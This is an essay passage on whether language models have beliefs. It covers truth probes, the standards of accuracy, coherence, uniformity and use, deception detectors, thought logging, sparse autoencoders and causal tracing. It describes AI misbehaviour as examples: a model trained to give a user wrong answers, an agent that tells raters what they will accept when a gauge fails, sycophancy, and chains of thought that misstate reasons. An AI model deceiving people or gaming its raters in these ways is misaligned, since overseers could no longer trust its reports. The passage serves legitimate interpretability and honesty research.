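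In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity, and reported high accuracy. Their statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none with "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original statements, perhaps whether the words in a sentence usually occur together, as "Paris", "capital" and "France" do.

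Herrmann and Levinstein responded with four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to different degrees. The first is *accuracy*. What we read from the state should be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to be well informed, since otherwise the state won't help explain the model's success. Accuracy can't be the only test, because we can check it only on claims whose truth is already settled. A probe that detected "true and easy to check online" would do as well on those claims as a probe that detected truth.

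*Coherence* requires the readings to fit together. If they are degrees of belief, they should at least roughly obey the rules of probability, so for any sentence S,

P(S) + P(not S) = 1

Suppose that a probe gives 0.9 for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.7 for "Canberra is not the capital of Australia". These add up to 1.6, so they can't both be degrees of belief that obey the rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Someone who bet by them would pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first sentence is true, and 70 cents for one that pays $1 if the second is. She would spend $1.60 and get back $1, whichever sentence is true.

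We could average 0.9 with 1 − 0.7 to get 0.6 for the first sentence, and give the second 0.4. These numbers are coherent only because we adjusted them, and we have no evidence that the model uses 0.6 for anything. We would be doing the model's reasoning for it, like the user who multiplied an adding machine's answers by 2π.

Coherence also requires that sentences describing the same situation get the same reading, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check this without knowing where the cup is. In 2022, Burns and colleagues used a version of coherence to find a model's beliefs without telling the probe which sentences were true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too. Many things besides belief are also coherent, since what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories, for instance, follows much the same logic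 as what is true in the real London.

Herrmann and Levinstein use *uniformity* to mean that the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects. If it works for cities, plants and arithmetic, we have some reason to trust it on questions whose answers we don't know. They report weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the direction in a network's activity that separated true from false statements about cities changed in some cases when the statements were negative. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience, since a model could track truth piecemeal and still use what it tracked, but its state would be hard for people to read.

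Their last standard, *use*, is that the state should affect the model's output as a belief would. Suppose a shopper wants to save money, and a model recommends a $50 record player over a $75 one. Researchers could then shift the model's internal state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false". If the model now recommends the $75 one, saying that it is cheaper, it was probably using that state. Marks and Tegmark altered states thought to represent truth in this way and looked at how a model classified statements as true or false. But we can predict a belief's effect only if we know the goal it serves, because a model could use a true belief about prices either to save the shopper money or to cheat them.

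### Lies, roles and changed beliefs

These probe results date from 2022–2024, and by 2025 researchers were trying to detect deception as well as truth. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that the main obstacle is now a lack of examples to test detectors on. To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to know that the model believes something else. They often infer this from what the model said in another context, but its belief may have changed with the context. They also often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario, which makes it unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone or is only playing a part.

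To see what difference this makes, imagine two models that give the same three answers about Australia. Suppose also that a probe which has done well on Herrmann and Levinstein's standards gives these readings for "Canberra is the capital":

| Situation | Answer from both models | Reading in model A | Reading in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Canberra | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reworded question | Sydney | 0.95 | 0.10 |
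| Playing the tourist | Sydney | 0.95 | 0.10 |

An interpretationist who had only the answers would have to say the same about both models. A representationalist would say that model A believes throughout that Canberra is the capital, but that something goes wrong between this belief and its answer to the reworded question, much as Leela sometimes computes a winning move and plays another. Model B's belief seems to change with the context. When it plays the tourist, it says what it then believes, so a detector that flagged a lie would be mistaken. Alternatively, the reading in model B may follow what is true in the story the model is telling. Researchers could test this by checking whether model B still uses "Canberra" for anything while in the role, such as a note to the user outside the story.

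Even when a model's wrong answers follow a clear pattern, they may not be lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a model that developers trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice. We could say that the model knows the truth and wants to mislead Alice, but it may just have learned to give wrong answers when it sees her name. The paper makes a similar point about a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned that whining gets it let out, and is not trying to change what the owner believes. We could test the model in a similar way by having Alice say that she has just looked up the capital of Australia and knows it is Canberra. If the model was trying to mislead her, it should change its approach.

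Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that a model will report its beliefs honestly, even if all the feedback during training is correct. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its surroundings. One of their examples is a weather reporter that learns to answer questions from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind.

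Suppose the agent and the people who rate its answers rely on the same wind gauge. The agent might report what it believes about the wind, or it might give the answer it predicts the raters will accept. While the gauge works, both kinds of agent give the same answers and earn the same rewards. If the gauge jams at zero and the agents find out, the honest one will estimate the wind from the other measurements, while the one that predicts the raters' judgments will report no wind because they will accept that answer.

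The theorem shows that good answers in training are not enough to make a model's statements a reliable guide to its beliefs. It does not show how likely training is to produce the second kind of agent, and it does not rule out methods that also examine a model's internals. It also does not refute interpretationism, since the two agents in this example would behave differently once the gauge jammed.

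### A log of a model's attitudes

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious use of a model's insides, which he calls *propositional interpretability*. Its long-term goal is *thought logging*, in which a second system would list a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they changed. In his simplest example, a chess player's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen to f8 will win, with a probability of 0.8, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

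A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, even if it has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. Chalmers calls such states *generalised propositional attitudes*. He does not insist that a machine must have a mind to be in them, and he thinks they may be enough to explain what AI systems do.

Existing methods provide only parts of a log. One is the *sparse auto-encoder*, a second network that represents a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2024, researchers used a version with 34 million features on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge. But a feature for a concept doesn't show what the model thinks about it. Features for "Canberra" and "capital" could both be active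 whether the model was asserting that Canberra is the capital, denying it or supposing it for the sake of argument.

Another feature was active when the model flattered people. Chalmers notes that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. So "It is being sycophantic" may describe only how the model behaves, and we can't tell from the feature alone whether the model also represents itself as sycophantic.

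*Causal tracing* is a method for finding the activity that leads a model to state a particular fact. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to find a middle layer that mattered when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When they changed that layer, the model said "Rome" and advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. The change affected more than one kind of answer, which suggests that they had altered something like a belief. Yet the altered model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower". In this respect, the change was more like a new instruction for responding to the tower's name than a fact the model could use when prompted with either the tower or Rome.

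Some models write out their reasoning in words before they answer. Chalmers warns against treating these *chains of thought* as a ready-made log of the model's attitudes, because they often misstate why the model gave its answer and probably leave out important attitudes.

Even a perfect method could not log everything a system believes, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most important ones, or letting people search for attitudes of a particular kind. In a neural network, he expects active attitudes to be in the activations and lasting ones in the weights.

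The chess program's supposed belief about its queen is a harder case, because a log of the active states in Cummins's aggressive program would not include it. Chalmers, who does not require attitudes to be inner sentences, wants to work out a system's attitudes from all the facts about its computation and surroundings, using a theory of what gives states their content. Such a theory might count the order in which the program considers its pieces, together with its scoring rule, as a belief about the queen.

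We don't yet have a complete theory of this kind, and current methods mostly look for particular states. Someone could still use a search to check whether a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. To find out, the logging system might have to play out many openings and count how often the queen came out early, as an opponent would.
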